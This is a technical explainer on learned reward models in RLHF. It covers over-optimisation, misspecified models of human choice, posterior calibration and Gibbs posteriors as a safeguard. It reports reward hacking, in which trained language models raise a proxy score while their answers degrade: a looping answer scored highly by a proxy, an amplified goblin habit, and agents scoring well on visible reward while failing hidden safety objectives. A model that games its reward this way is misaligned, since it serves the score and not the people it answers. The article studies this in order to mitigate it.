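# Gibbs posteriors over reward functions as a guard against over-optimising a learned reward model

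## Learned reward models, over-optimisation and Bayesian uncertainty

Developers train many language models partly with a reward model, a neural network fitted to people's choices between pairs of responses. The reward model scores each response, and training pushes the language model towards responses with high scores. Because the reward model captures what people want only imperfectly, a language model trained hard enough against it can keep raising its score while its answers get worse. Researchers call this over-optimisation, or reward hacking. One proposed guard replaces the single reward model with a Gibbs posterior, a probability distribution over possible reward functions that a statistician can deliberately make wider than standard Bayesian inference would. The language model then trains on a cautious summary of that distribution.

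### From comparisons to a trained policy

The training procedure is called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). Two papers from OpenAI gave it its familiar form. *Learning to summarize from human feedback* (Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues, 2020) used it to improve summaries of Reddit posts, and *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) extended it to following general instructions.

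It starts from a language model that has been trained on a large body of text and then on example answers written by people. In reinforcement learning, this model is called a policy because it assigns a probability to every possible response to a prompt. The policy at this stage is the reference policy.

Ouyang and colleagues hired about 40 contractors and asked them to rank four to nine responses to each prompt. Ranking nine responses yields 36 pairwise comparisons, each with a winner and a loser.

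To build the reward model, developers take a language model, remove its last layer and put in its place a layer that outputs a single number, r. They fit it with the Bradley–Terry formula, which dates from 1952 and turns a difference in reward into a probability of choice:

P(A preferred to B) = sigmoid(r(A) − r(B)), where sigmoid(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z)).

Two responses with equal rewards each win half the time. A gap of one point gives the better response a 73% chance of winning, and three points gives it 95%. Fitting the network means adjusting its weights to make the recorded choices as probable as possible, which is equivalent to minimising the average of −log sigmoid(r(winner) − r(loser)). The formula rests on assumptions about how people choose, some of which are false. It also doesn't fix the zero point of the scale. Liu, Shi and Sun (2026) point out in their survey, *Reinforcement Learning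 from Human Feedback*, that comparisons identify only differences in reward, so adding ten points to every response's reward changes nothing.

Last, the developers train the policy to maximise

average reward − β × KL(policy ‖ reference policy).

The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence measures how far one probability distribution differs from another. Here it is the average, over responses that the trained policy produces, of the logarithm of the ratio between a response's probability after training and its probability before. The KL coefficient β sets how strongly this divergence is penalised. Stiennon and colleagues used the penalty to keep the policy from collapsing onto a single kind of output and to keep its responses similar to those on which the reward model was trained.

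At the objective's optimum, each response's probability is proportional to its reference probability times exp(r/β). One extra point of reward multiplies a response's relative odds by about 2.7 at β = 1 and by about 22,000 at β = 0.1. A one-point error in the reward model has the same effect as a one-point difference in quality, and a low β magnifies both.

The method works well enough to have become standard. Ouyang and colleagues used it to train a 1.3-billion-parameter model, and labellers preferred its outputs to those of the 175-billion-parameter GPT-3. For mathematics and code, developers can now often use an automatic checker instead of a reward model, but Liu and colleagues note that such checkers measure quality only narrowly and miss things like helpfulness and tone.

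There is a simpler way to use a reward model, which leaves the policy's weights alone. Best-of-n sampling draws n responses from the reference policy and returns the one with the highest reward. Larger n means harder optimisation, and the usual formula for the distance from the reference policy is

KL = log n − (n − 1)/n.

To derive it, let v be the share of the reference policy's responses that score below a given response. Best-of-n makes that response more likely by a factor of n × v^(n−1), so the KL divergence is the average of log n + (n − 1) log v over the winning responses. For a winner, log v averages −1/n, which makes the divergence log n − (n − 1)/n. With n = 1,000, this is 6.91 − 1.00, or about 5.9 nats (the unit for natural logarithms). The derivation assumes that no two samples coincide. Beirami and colleagues (2024) proved in *Theoretical guarantees on the best-of-n alignment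 policy* that the formula is in general only an upper bound. For example, if a policy always gives the same answer, choosing the best of a thousand samples doesn't change it, and the KL divergence is zero.

### Measuring over-optimisation

Stiennon and colleagues observed over-optimisation with human labellers. They trained a series of policies against one reward model at different values of β and asked people to compare the summaries with human-written ones. The summaries improved with light optimisation, but as optimisation increased further, people liked them less and less, contrary to the reward model's predictions. Eventually the reward model's scores correlated negatively with human preferences.

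Human labels cost too much for a finer study, so Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, replaced the human labellers with a 6-billion-parameter "gold" reward model, whose score counts as the true reward. The gold model labelled 100,000 pairs of responses, always marking the higher-scoring response as preferred. They trained smaller proxy reward models, with between 3 million and 3 billion parameters, on 90,000 of those pairs, then optimised policies against the proxies and scored the results with the gold model. Coste, Anwar and colleagues (2023), in *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization*, explain that the proxies are smaller than the gold model to imitate the real situation, where human preferences are too complex for a network of finite capacity to capture.

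The gold score first rose and then fell while the proxy score went on climbing. With d for the square root of the KL divergence, Gao and colleagues found that two simple curves fit the gain in gold score:

- best-of-n sampling: d × (a − b × d)
- reinforcement learning: d × (a − b × log d)

The constant a describes the early gain and b the decay. For best-of-n, the gain peaks at d = a/(2b) and falls to zero at d = a/b, where the KL divergence is four times its value at the peak. The curve was chosen using data up to n = 1,000, and it then predicted the results up to n = 60,000.

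Larger proxies had a smaller b, and more comparisons also helped, though proxies trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons barely beat chance. At any given distance from the reference policy, runs with and without the KL penalty reached the same gold score, so the penalty's effect resembled stopping the training early. Gao and colleagues warn that this result may depend on their training settings. If it holds more widely, a developer who wants a higher peak gold score has to improve the reward signal itself.

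If the proxy equalled the true reward plus independent random error, and both were normally distributed, optimising the proxy would on average raise the true reward more slowly than the proxy, but would never lower it. Each extra point of proxy reward would bring, on average, a fraction of a point of true reward, equal to the variance of the true reward divided by the sum of the two variances. With equal variances the fraction is one half. Gao and colleagues concluded that the fall in true reward must come either from error with a different distribution or from something other than independent noise, and they thought the main cause was failure outside the training data. For example, if longer answers are better throughout the training data, the proxy rewards length without limit, and optimisation leads the policy to write answers so long that extra length no longer improves them.

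*Bayesian Reward Models for LLM Alignment* (Yang, Robeyns and colleagues, 2024) reports an extreme gap between proxy and gold scores. The researchers trained a policy at length against a small proxy reward model, then asked it for an example of a company that gives back to the community. The response degenerated into a loop about ensuring compliance, integrity, "quality and quality and quality". The proxy scored it at 7.1 and the gold model at −0.9.

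These experiments used models that are small or old by the standards of 2026, but the pattern has persisted. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, repeated the gold-model design with a 70-billion-parameter gold model, proxies of 0.6 to 4 billion parameters and up to 300,000 comparisons. They recorded the best gold score that best-of-n could reach with each amount of data and found that it grows with the square root of the logarithm of the number of comparisons, so going from 600 comparisons to 300,000 raises it by only about 40%. Their theory also implies that the KL divergence a policy can usefully reach grows only with the logarithm of the number of comparisons, and that a policy which moves further risks over-optimising.

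Flawed rewards also affect deployed systems. OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) investigates why its models, from GPT-5.1 onwards, increasingly mentioned goblins and gremlins in metaphors. The company found that a reward signal meant to encourage an optional "Nerdy" personality scored answers containing those words above other answers to the same problem in 76.2% of the datasets it audited. The personality accounted for 2.5% of ChatGPT's responses and 66.7% of its goblin mentions, yet during training the habit grew by nearly the same proportion in samples without it. OpenAI does not say that the signal came from human comparisons, or that overall quality fell, so the case shows optimisation amplifying an unintended preference but not a full rise and fall in quality. *Reward Hacking in Language Model Agents* (2026) reports more serious behaviour in an older set of small safety test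 environments, where frontier models with no training on the task reach a high visible reward while doing badly on hidden safety objectives.

### Posteriors and three sources of error

A conventional reward model scores the looping answer 7.1 without indicating that this score is less reliable than any other. Bayesian statistics represents that uncertainty by giving the unknown quantity a probability distribution. Suppose a statistician wants to estimate the probability q that people prefer response A to response B, and starts by treating every value between 0 and 1 as equally plausible. If eight out of ten people choose A, the updated distribution for q has a mean of 0.75, with 95% of its mass between 0.48 and 0.94.

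The starting distribution is the prior. The likelihood is the probability of the observed choices for each value of q, here proportional to q^8 × (1 − q)^2. Multiplying the two and rescaling gives the posterior. The range from 0.48 to 0.94 is a 95% credible interval, and the equivalent for several unknowns is a credible region. For a reward model the unknowns are the network's weights, so a posterior over weights gives each response a mean reward and a spread around it. Yang and colleagues wanted the spread because it should be large for responses unlike the training data, and a heavily optimised policy tends to produce such responses. A training method can then lower the reward wherever the spread is large. Hahami, Zimmermann and colleagues (2026) call this strategy pessimism in *A Unifying Lens on Reward Uncertainty in RLHF*.

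How much this helps depends on why the reward model is wrong, and there are three quite different reasons.

The reward model may have too little data. In *Overcoming Reward Overoptimization via Adversarial Policy Optimization with Lightweight Uncertainty Estimation*, Zhang, Ton and colleagues (2024) attribute over-optimisation to finite preference data, a problem that worsens as the policy's responses drift away from the ones people compared. A posterior represents this scarcity as a wider credible interval. With 80 choices out of 100 rather than eight out of ten, the interval narrows to roughly 0.71 to 0.87, and where there are no comparisons it stays wide.

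The labels may be noisy. Ouyang and colleagues' labellers agreed with one another only 72.6% of the time. Noise slows learning, but it averages out if it has the form that the likelihood assumes. Aouad and colleagues tested this by drawing labels at random from the Bradley–Terry formula, which reversed 33.6% of them. The same growth law still fitted well, though slightly less closely.

The statistical model may also be wrong. Suppose A and B are equally good, but the labelling screen always shows A on the left, and people pick the left-hand response four times in five out of habit. A statistician whose likelihood has no term for position will mistake the habit for quality. After 10,000 comparisons, the posterior for the probability that people prefer A is centred on 0.8, with a credible interval from about 0.79 to 0.81. The correct value is 0.5, and more data will only narrow the interval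 around 0.8. Statisticians call a model misspecified when no setting of its parameters matches the process that produced the data.

A reward model can be misspecified in several ways. The network may be unable to represent the true reward, or the Bradley–Terry formula may misdescribe how people choose. The likelihood may also wrongly assume that comparisons are independent. Ouyang and colleagues found that comparisons from the same labelling task are highly correlated, so treating the 36 pairs from one ranking as independent observations will make the posterior too narrow.

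The cause of a reward model's error is often hard to identify. Stiennon and colleagues tested their larger reward model on edits that improved a summary by shortening it. The model scored the improved version higher 62.6% of the time, whereas people preferred it 76.4% of the time. This bias towards longer summaries could come from scarce data on good short summaries or from a wrong model of what labellers respond to.

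Gold-model experiments cannot settle the matter, because they are good evidence about scarce data and random noise but weak evidence about a false model of human choice. They do include one kind of misspecification, since a small proxy may well be unable to represent a large gold model. But Gao and colleagues list as their main limitation that the design misses any mismatch between the labels and what people intend, and in the noisy runs of Aouad and colleagues the Bradley–Terry formula is true by construction.

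Ordinary Bayesian inference handles scarce data and well-modelled noise, because the posterior stays wide until enough comparisons have come in. If the model is wrong, the posterior narrows just as fast, around an answer that may be false. A statistician who knows the model is wrong can slow the narrowing by giving each comparison less than full weight, although this mainly widens the posterior and moves its centre much less. Can widening a posterior over rewards in this way protect a policy from the errors of a wrong model?

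## How models of human choice go wrong, and what that does to a posterior

The answer depends on whether the wrong model has left the posterior too narrow or centred it in the wrong place.

### What Bradley–Terry assumes

Shen, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *The Missing Coefficients*, use the Bradley–Terry formula to infer one user's tastes from a few pairwise choices, and they state its assumptions: there is one true reward, all the choices share one noise level, and the labels are independent once the pairs are fixed. Preferences must then be transitive, because the reward ranks all the options on a single scale.

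People's choices sometimes violate transitivity. Toyoda (2026), in *A Likelihood-Ratio Test for Verifying Weak Stochastic Transitivity*, uses one of the least demanding versions of the property: if A beats B at least half the time, and B beats C at least half the time, then A must beat C at least half the time. Bradley–Terry implies this, yet Toyoda lists reported violations ranging from Amos Tversky's 1969 psychology experiments to recent data on e-sports. Toyoda also notes that the usual tests assume transitivity at the start, so passing one means only that the dataset did not provide enough evidence against it. AI judges, which some developers use alongside human labellers, also make circular judgements. *LFQA-HP-1M* (2026), a dataset of preferences between long answers, reports rates of 4.7% for GPT-4o, 12.2% for Llama-4 and 15.3% for Gemini-2.5, all of which are now old models.

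Bradley–Terry requires much more than that there be no circular preferences. It sets the gap in reward between two responses equal to the log-odds of the choice, log(p/(1 − p)), so the log-odds for A over B and for B over C must add up to the log-odds for A over C. If A beats B 73% of the time and B beats C 73% of the time, A must beat C 88% of the time. *Attention Limited Reward Learning* (Xing, 2026) proves that a reward can match a set of choice probabilities exactly if and only if the log-odds sum to zero around every loop of comparisons. The paper also examines human votes from Chatbot Arena, a website where visitors choose between the answers of two language models. The sums differed from zero by more than sampling noise would explain, so no single score per model can reproduce the votes. But the votes pool many people and many prompts, so this doesn't show that any one voter has circular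 preferences.

Xing's explanation is limited attention. A vote can split evenly because two answers are about equally good, or because one is much better in a way that few people notice, as when the other is fluent but subtly misleading. Bradley–Terry treats both cases as a small gap in reward.

A Bradley–Terry fit can reverse a ranking even when the majority is right on every pair. Suppose people compare three answers in pairs, with the same number of votes on each pair. A beats B and C with 55% of the votes each, perhaps because A is a long technical answer whose merits take effort to check. B and C are short and easy to compare, and B beats C with 75%. Because each pair gets equal votes, the fit ranks the answers by their total share of wins, which is 0.55 + 0.55 = 1.10 for A and 0.45 + 0.75 = 1.20 for B. The fitted reward for B ends up about 0.14 points higher than the reward for A. Ranking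 by total wins is a voting rule called the Borda count. *Mind the Gap* (Mohri and Zhong, 2026) cites work by Gölz and colleagues which found that direct preference optimisation, a method that trains a policy on comparisons without a separate reward model, in effect acts like a Borda count when people's preferences differ.

Pooling choices from people with different tastes can also produce cycles that no individual's preferences contain. If one rater prefers A to B to C, a second prefers B to C to A, and a third prefers C to A to B, then two of the three prefer A to B, two prefer B to C, and two prefer C to A. *Is Complexity the Problem?* (2026) reanalyses an experiment in which people chose between pairs of snack foods from a set of 17. The choices violated a condition that every model with a single common scale must meet, including Bradley–Terry. The analysis found that differences in taste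 were enough to account for all the violations, without assuming that some comparisons were harder than others.

*From RLHF to Direct Alignment* (2026) cites a proof by Qin and colleagues that pairwise choices alone cannot identify the mix of preferences in a group of annotators, and that rankings of at least three responses are necessary.

Raters differ in how noisy their choices are as well as in taste. In a second dataset, of perceptual judgements, Xing found that evaluators varied sixfold in how sensitive their choices were to the size of a difference. For *WorldJen* (2026), a benchmark of video-generating models, seven annotators cast 2,696 votes and agreed on only 66.9% of the pairs they shared. Krippendorff's alpha was 0.273, where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement. Careless votes and honest disagreement both lower alpha, but a likelihood with one reward and one noise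 level can only model both as noise.

Independence also fails because of how developers assemble their data. *From Normative Frameworks to Alignment Data* (2026) describes a dataset of 5,386 preference pairs. The pairs come from 2,243 prompts and contain only 2,357 distinct winning responses, because most winners appear against two or three different losers. An annotator who misjudges one winner therefore puts two or three wrong labels into the data. *HelpSteer3-Preference* (2025), an open dataset of human judgements, keeps only the three annotations for each task that agree most with one another. This is a reasonable way to discard careless work, but the remaining labels agree more than independent labels would.

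Developers know that the Bradley–Terry formula is an approximation. *Skywork-Reward-V2* (2025), which documents a family of open reward models, describes it as a "smooth surrogate" for preferences that are noisy and partly intransitive. The team looks for contradictory regions of its data and corrects or down-weights them before they dominate training. This removes some inconsistency, but it misses errors that all the raters make in the same direction, because those errors don't produce contradictions.

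### The rationality coefficient

The usual Bradley–Terry formula leaves one parameter out of sight. Older research on inferring rewards from behaviour makes it explicit. In inverse reinforcement learning, a learner observes someone acting and works out what reward would explain the actions. Brown, Cui and Niekum (2019), in *Risk-Aware Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, use the common Bayesian version, in which the probability that the person takes action a in situation s is

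P(a | s) = exp(c × Q(s, a)) / sum over every available action b of exp(c × Q(s, b)).

Here Q(s, a) is the total future reward from taking action a and acting optimally from then on. The rationality coefficient c represents the learner's confidence in the person's ability to choose the best action. At c = 0 the person chooses at random, and as c grows they come closer to always choosing the best action. Researchers call someone who follows this rule Boltzmann-rational.

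With two responses to choose between and no later steps, the rule becomes

P(A preferred to B) = sigmoid(c × (r(A) − r(B))).

This is Bradley–Terry with an adjustable noise level. The ordinary formula sets c to 1, which doesn't restrict the model as long as the scale of the rewards is free. Choice probabilities depend only on c times the reward gap, so doubling c and halving every reward leaves them unchanged.

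Real people depart from the rule in ways other than noise. Chan, Critch and Dragan (2021), in *Human irrationality*, simulated the consequences because an experimenter who studies real people never knows their true reward. They generated 20 small random environments, each with ten states, two actions and 64 candidate reward functions. Each simulated person acted with one distortion, such as short-sightedness, optimism, an illusion of control or an aversion to losses. A Bayesian learner then observed up to 30 moves and computed the exact posterior over the 64 candidates.

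Chan and colleagues scored the learner by its log loss, which is minus the logarithm of the probability that the posterior gives to the true reward. A learner that ignores the evidence and spreads its belief evenly scores log 64, about 4.2. When the learner assumed that a systematically irrational person was Boltzmann-rational with c = 10, it could do worse than if it had kept its prior. This requires the learner to become confident of something false, whereas pure noise under a correct model would leave it roughly where it started.

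In one of their examples, a short-sighted person in a grid walks to a small nearby reward instead of a larger distant one, because the larger one lies beyond the few steps the person plans ahead. Under the Boltzmann model, that walk is likely only if the nearby reward is not much smaller than the distant one, so that is what the learner concludes. Seeing the person take the same walk again would strengthen the conclusion.

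The wrong model caused more of the trouble than the irrationality did. When the learner was given the type of distortion but not its strength, it often did much better than with the Boltzmann model. When it was given both, most kinds of irrational behaviour could be more informative than perfectly rational behaviour. In a driving simulation with four candidate rewards, the learner gained 0.004 nats of information, out of a possible 1.39, from watching a driver who planned seven steps ahead, and 0.70 nats from watching one who planned three steps ahead. The second driver was more informative because its manoeuvres varied with the reward, whereas the first did much the same thing whatever the reward was.

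These are toy environments that involve sequences of actions rather than comparisons between texts. They show that a Bayesian learner with a poor model of people can do worse after updating on the data than it would have done with its prior alone.

### Which errors matter

Hong, Bhatia and Dragan (2022) proved in *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models* that a small error in the model of human choice can cause a large error in the reward, but that under some conditions the error in the reward stays small.

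Hong and colleagues' negative result concerns the worst case. For any set of demonstrations with continuous actions and any tolerance, however small, they construct a person whose behaviour stays within that tolerance of the assumed model in every situation and for every reward, and for whom the observed actions are the most probable ones. The squared error in the inferred reward is still more than half the maximum possible squared error. The construction changes the person's behaviour at exactly the actions in the dataset, so the researchers doubt that it would arise in practice.

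The positive result needs an extra condition, strong log-concavity. Roughly, this means that the log-probability of each action, as a function of the reward parameters, curves downwards everywhere by at least some amount m. The expected squared error in the reward parameters is then at most 2/m times the average KL divergence between the person's behaviour and the model's predictions. Improving the model of human choice therefore tightens the bound. In simulations with gridworlds and a lunar-landing game, small errors in the model did not lead to large errors in the reward.

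For a single Bradley–Terry comparison, the curvature is p(1 − p), where p is the predicted share of votes for A. It equals 0.25 at an even split and only 0.01 when p is 99%, so the bound is weak for lopsided pairs. The bound also gives no useful guarantee when the model of human choice is badly wrong.

In *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Joar Skalse and Alessandro Abate (2023) judge a learned reward by what it will be used for. They assume the learner has unlimited data, so that only the model of behaviour can cause errors, and consider two standards. The strict standard requires the learned reward to rank all policies in the same order as the true reward does, while the lenient one requires only that the two rewards have the same optimal policies.

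Under the strict standard, the Boltzmann-rational model is robust to a wrong value of c but to no other error. Two rewards order all policies identically only if one can be turned into the other by multiplying it by a positive constant, or by two kinds of adjustment that do not affect how policies compare. Those adjustments don't change a Boltzmann-rational person's behaviour either, so only the constant can change it, and a wrong c has exactly the same effect as multiplying the reward by a positive constant.

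The lenient standard allows much more error. The learner will find the right optimal policies as long as the person takes every action with some probability and takes the best actions most often. A learner that assumes perfectly optimal behaviour tolerates no error by either standard.

A wrong c can still affect language model training when there is a KL penalty. Multiplying all rewards by a positive constant does not change which of two responses scores higher or how policies rank by average reward, so best-of-n sampling returns the same winner. But training with a KL penalty depends on r/β, so the constant changes the balance between reward and penalty. If raters really have c = 1 and the developer assumes c = 2 while estimating rewards on that scale, the inferred reward gaps will be half their true size, and the trained policy will be the one that the correct rewards would have produced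 at twice the β.

The first paper treats two rewards as either equivalent or not, so a tiny error counts as much as a huge one. Skalse and Abate (2024), in *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification*, replace this with a distance between 0 and 1, where 0 means that two rewards order all policies the same way. They criticise Hong and colleagues for measuring the difference between parameters. This difference is large between a reward and a hundred times that reward, even though both lead to the same decisions, and small between a tiny reward and its negative, which lead to opposite decisions.

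The result is worse under the new distance. If behaviour varies continuously with the reward, as it does in the Boltzmann-rational model, then however small we require deviations in behaviour to be, no bound below 1 on the distance holds for all of them. An example with two responses, A and B, shows why this is plausible. If A is better than B by 0.01 points, people with c = 1 choose A 50.25% of the time, and if A is worse by 0.01 points, they choose it 49.75% of the time. An unmodelled deviation of half a percentage point is therefore enough to make one case look like the other.

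In two further theorems, Skalse and Abate show that errors approaching 0.5 are possible if the learner's model is even slightly wrong about either how heavily people discount future rewards or what their actions lead to. They describe this as nearly the distance between two unrelated (orthogonal) rewards.

These are worst cases over all possible rewards, so we can infer little from them about typical ones. Skalse and Abate suggest that restricting the set of candidate rewards might remove some of the bad pairs, and the near-tie above matters little to a developer who loses only 0.01 points by getting it wrong. The theorems about discounting and consequences also matter less when raters compare two finished answers, since no later steps enter the formula, than when they judge an AI agent's long sequences of actions. The result about c is harder to dismiss, because shared habits and uneven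 attention do much more than change the scale.

Researchers also cannot expect to remove the errors by improving the model of human choice. Skalse and Abate (2024) remark in *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* that a complete account of how preferences lead to behaviour would settle many of the main questions of psychology and cognitive science. They also cite a proof by Armstrong and Mindermann that learning the reward and the model of behaviour together from the same data, with a bias towards simple explanations, always admits degenerate solutions.

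### Where the posterior settles, and how wide it is

If no parameter value is correct, the posterior still has to concentrate somewhere. Wu and Martin (2020), in *A comparison of learning rate selection methods in generalized Bayesian inference*, summarise the classical result. Write P* for the process that really generates the data and P(θ) for the model's prediction under parameter θ. As data accumulate, under suitable conditions, the posterior concentrates on

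θ† = the value of θ that minimises KL(P* ‖ P(θ)).

The pseudo-true parameter is the one with the lowest expected log-loss on new data. Shen and colleagues prove that their posterior converges to this parameter, and that it converges to the user's true weights only if the Bradley–Terry assumption holds.

The pseudo-true parameter need not describe any rater. Suppose that half the raters are careful, with c = 3, and half click at random, with c = 0. As a group, they choose the better response 73% of the time on pairs with a true gap of one point, and 75% of the time on pairs with a gap of two points. A statistician who knows the gaps and fits a single c to equal numbers of both kinds of pair gets about 0.65, which predicts 66% and 78%. This value minimises the KL divergence from the raters' choices to the model's predictions, even though no rater has that coefficient and the average coefficient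 is 1.5.

A model that is close in KL divergence can still get the order wrong, as in the example of three answers where B wrongly comes first. Mohri and Zhong similarly prove that a neural network's log-loss can come arbitrarily close to the best achievable on pairs of responses it can barely tell apart, such as near-synonyms, even when it ranks them in the wrong order.

How wide the posterior is around θ† is a separate matter, and two matrices govern it. Let p(y | θ) be the probability that the model gives to an observation y. Both matrices are averages over the real process P*, taken at θ†:

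- V is minus the average matrix of second derivatives of log p(y | θ). It measures curvature, meaning how sharply the fit gets worse as θ moves away from θ†.
- Λ is the average of the gradient of log p(y | θ) multiplied by its own transpose. It measures how much the pull of a single observation on the estimate varies from one observation to the next.

Kleijn and van der Vaart proved in 2012 that, under regularity conditions, the posterior from n observations is approximately a normal distribution centred on the maximum-likelihood estimate, with covariance

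V⁻¹ / n.

The estimate itself varies from one dataset to another, and its real covariance, for independent observations, is approximately

V⁻¹ Λ V⁻¹ / n,

which statisticians call the sandwich formula because Λ sits between two copies of V⁻¹. If the model is correct, Λ equals V, the sandwich collapses to V⁻¹/n, and a 95% credible region contains the true parameter in about 95% of datasets. In a misspecified model the two matrices can differ, and nothing in the posterior registers Λ.

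If the model gives probability p that a rater chooses A over B in a single comparison, the gradient of the log-likelihood with respect to the reward gap is 1 − p when the rater chooses A and −p when the rater chooses B. The curvature is p(1 − p). Suppose the model predicts 99% on some pairs where only 90% of people choose A. The curvature there is 0.0099, while the squared gradient averages 0.098, about ten times as large. If such pairs dominate the data, the estimate will vary far more between datasets than the width of the posterior suggests.

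Wu and Martin note that the share of datasets in which a credible region contains θ† can fall arbitrarily far below the stated level. When Λ is smaller than V, the region is instead wider than it needs to be. Good coverage in a simulation is reassuring only if the simulation allows the model to be wrong. Shen and colleagues found that their 90% intervals contained the true weights 88.9% of the time with ten comparisons and 89.2% with 25, but they drew the simulated choices from their own model and prior.

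Even a region with perfect coverage would only cover θ†, the value the estimate approaches as data accumulate. The sandwich formula corrects the uncertainty about θ†, but it doesn't show whether θ† matches what people want.

### Two worked cases

The two problems can occur separately. In both cases below, a statistician estimates the gap r(A) − r(B) using Bradley–Terry with c = 1 and a very flat prior, and 70% of the recorded comparisons favour A.

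| | Case 1: false independence | Case 2: systematic bias |
|---|---|---|
| Recorded comparisons | 100 | 10,000 |
| Independent opinions | 10 | 10,000 |
| Estimated gap | 0.85 | 0.85 |
| Posterior standard deviation | 0.22 | 0.022 |
| Real standard deviation of the estimate | 0.69 | 0.022 |
| Source of the error | copied opinions | raters reward length |

The estimated gap is the log-odds of 70%, log(0.7/0.3) = 0.85. Each comparison adds a curvature of 0.7 × 0.3 = 0.21, so the posterior standard deviation is 1/√(0.21n) for n recorded comparisons.

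In Case 1, seven of ten people preferred A, and the dataset records each person's opinion ten times. Repetition in real datasets is less crude, such as shared winners or several pairs from one ranking, but it has the same kind of effect. With n = 100, the formula gives a standard deviation of 0.22 and a 95% credible interval from 0.42 to 1.27, which seems to establish that people prefer A. With n = 10, the actual number of people, the standard deviation is 0.69 and the interval runs from −0.51 to 2.20, so the data are also compatible with a preference for B.

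The narrow interval misses the true gap far more often than it should. Suppose that 70% of all potential raters favour A, so the true gap is 0.85. If six or eight of the ten raters favour A instead of seven, the statistician's interval misses that gap. Exactly seven favour A with probability 0.27, so the supposed 95% interval contains the true gap only 27% of the time.

A routine application of the sandwich formula would miss this error. It treats each comparison as a separate observation, and the squared gradient then also averages 0.21, so Λ = V and the formula gives 0.22 again. The statistician has to treat each block of ten copies as one observation. A block's gradient is ten times that of a single comparison, so its square is a hundred times as large and Λ = 21. The curvature is only ten times as large, so V = 2.1. With ten blocks, the variance is 21/(2.1² × 10) = 0.48, and its square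 root is the correct 0.69. Copying opinions doesn't favour A or B, so the centre of the posterior needs no correction. A learning rate below one, which gives the data less weight, can therefore repair the error in Case 1.

Case 2 has 10,000 independent comparisons, each from a different person. Response A is longer than B but slightly worse, with a true gap of −0.3, so people who judged on quality alone would choose A 43% of the time. These raters favour longer responses without meaning to, which adds 1.15 to the log-odds of choosing A. The total is then 0.85, and A gets 70% of the votes.

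The posterior standard deviation is now 0.022, and the 95% interval runs from 0.80 to 0.89. This accurately describes how people vote. If another 10,000 people compared the same responses, the estimate would move by about 0.02, as the posterior implies, so the standard deviation needs no sandwich correction. But the true gap is more than 50 standard deviations from the posterior's centre of 0.85. With 100,000 comparisons, the standard deviation would fall to 0.007 and the centre would stay at 0.85.

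Case 2 also lies outside the guarantees that Skalse and Abate proved for the Boltzmann-rational model. It fails the strict standard because the error is not just a matter of scale. It also fails the lenient one, since raters choose the worse response most often.

Checking the model's fit wouldn't expose the problem either. Xing shows that if a bias gives each response a fixed bonus for its format or length, Bradley–Terry can fit the choices perfectly by absorbing the bonus into the reward. Xing also proves that comparisons alone cannot in general separate what people value from what they notice and what they favour by default. More data, a different prior or a larger network won't help, because many incompatible rewards produce the same choice probabilities. Separating them requires another source of information, such as an experiment that varies length while holding quality fixed.

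Anca Dragan, who worked on several of these results and leads AI safety research at Google DeepMind, made a similar distinction in her talk *Implications of Human Model Misspecification for Alignment* (2024). She recommended keeping a full distribution over rewards instead of a single estimate, because it guards against spurious correlations, such as a reward model learning to reward emojis because they appeared in answers people liked. But if the feedback is systematically biased, she said, "you'll infer very bad, wrong things anyways".

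## The Gibbs posterior and what its learning rate changes

The Gibbs posterior makes precise the idea of giving each comparison less than full weight. It combines a prior, a loss that measures how badly a parameter value θ fits an observation, and a learning rate η:

posterior(θ) ∝ prior(θ) × exp(−η × total loss of θ on the data).

If one parameter value's total loss is one unit lower than another's, the data multiply the odds in its favour by e^η. At η = 0 the posterior equals the prior. When the loss is minus the log-likelihood, the posterior is proportional to the prior times the likelihood raised to the power η. Statisticians call this a power posterior or tempered posterior, and at η = 1 it is the ordinary Bayesian posterior. The learning rate η is unrelated to the step size of gradient descent, which has the same name.

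In the earlier example, where eight out of ten people chose A, η = 0.5 turns the likelihood q^8 × (1 − q)^2 into q^4 × (1 − q), which is the likelihood for four people out of five. The 95% credible interval widens from 0.48–0.94 to 0.36–0.96. The most probable value is still 0.8, but the mean falls from 0.75 to 0.71 because the prior has more weight.

The Gibbs posterior also solves an optimisation problem. Of all distributions q over θ, it is the one that minimises

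η × (average total loss under q) + KL(q ‖ prior).

To see this, let Z be the constant that makes the posterior sum to one, so that η × loss = log prior − log posterior − log Z. Substituting this into the objective gives KL(q ‖ Gibbs posterior) − log Z. Only the first term depends on q, and it is zero when q is the Gibbs posterior and positive otherwise.

RLHF training has the same form, with the reference policy as the prior, the negative reward as the loss, and 1/β as η. A low η keeps the posterior close to the prior, just as a high β keeps the policy close to the reference policy. In the seminar talk *The Bayesian hangover*, Knoblauch (2025) uses the optimisation form to generalise further, by replacing the KL divergence with another measure or by allowing only distributions q that a computer can handle.

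### Why update on a loss at all

Bayes' theorem requires a likelihood. Bissiri, Holmes and Walker (2016) argue in *A general framework for updating belief distributions* that beliefs can be updated validly without one. They want to learn the parameter value with the lowest expected loss under the process that generates the data, and this value exists whether or not any model is correct.

Their argument, as *A Robust Bayesian Exponentially Tilted Empirical Likelihood Method* (2018) summarises it, treats the posterior as a decision. A coherent decision-maker should prefer the distribution over θ with the lower expected loss. If the data are independent of the prior, a distribution's total loss is the sum of two parts, one for its fit to the data and one for its departure from the prior. Bissiri and Walker's *Converting information into probability measures with the Kullback–Leibler divergence*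 (2012) had already derived the KL divergence as the measure of that departure. Minimising the total loss gives the Gibbs posterior.

Coherence also means that someone who updates on 50 comparisons, and then on 50 more with the first posterior as the new prior, should end up with the same beliefs as someone who updates on all 100 at once. The exponential has this property because exp(−ηa) × exp(−ηb) = exp(−η(a + b)), where a and b are the losses on the two batches. Multiplying the prior by 1/(1 + loss) instead would also favour parameters that fit well, but two small updates would give a different posterior from one large one.

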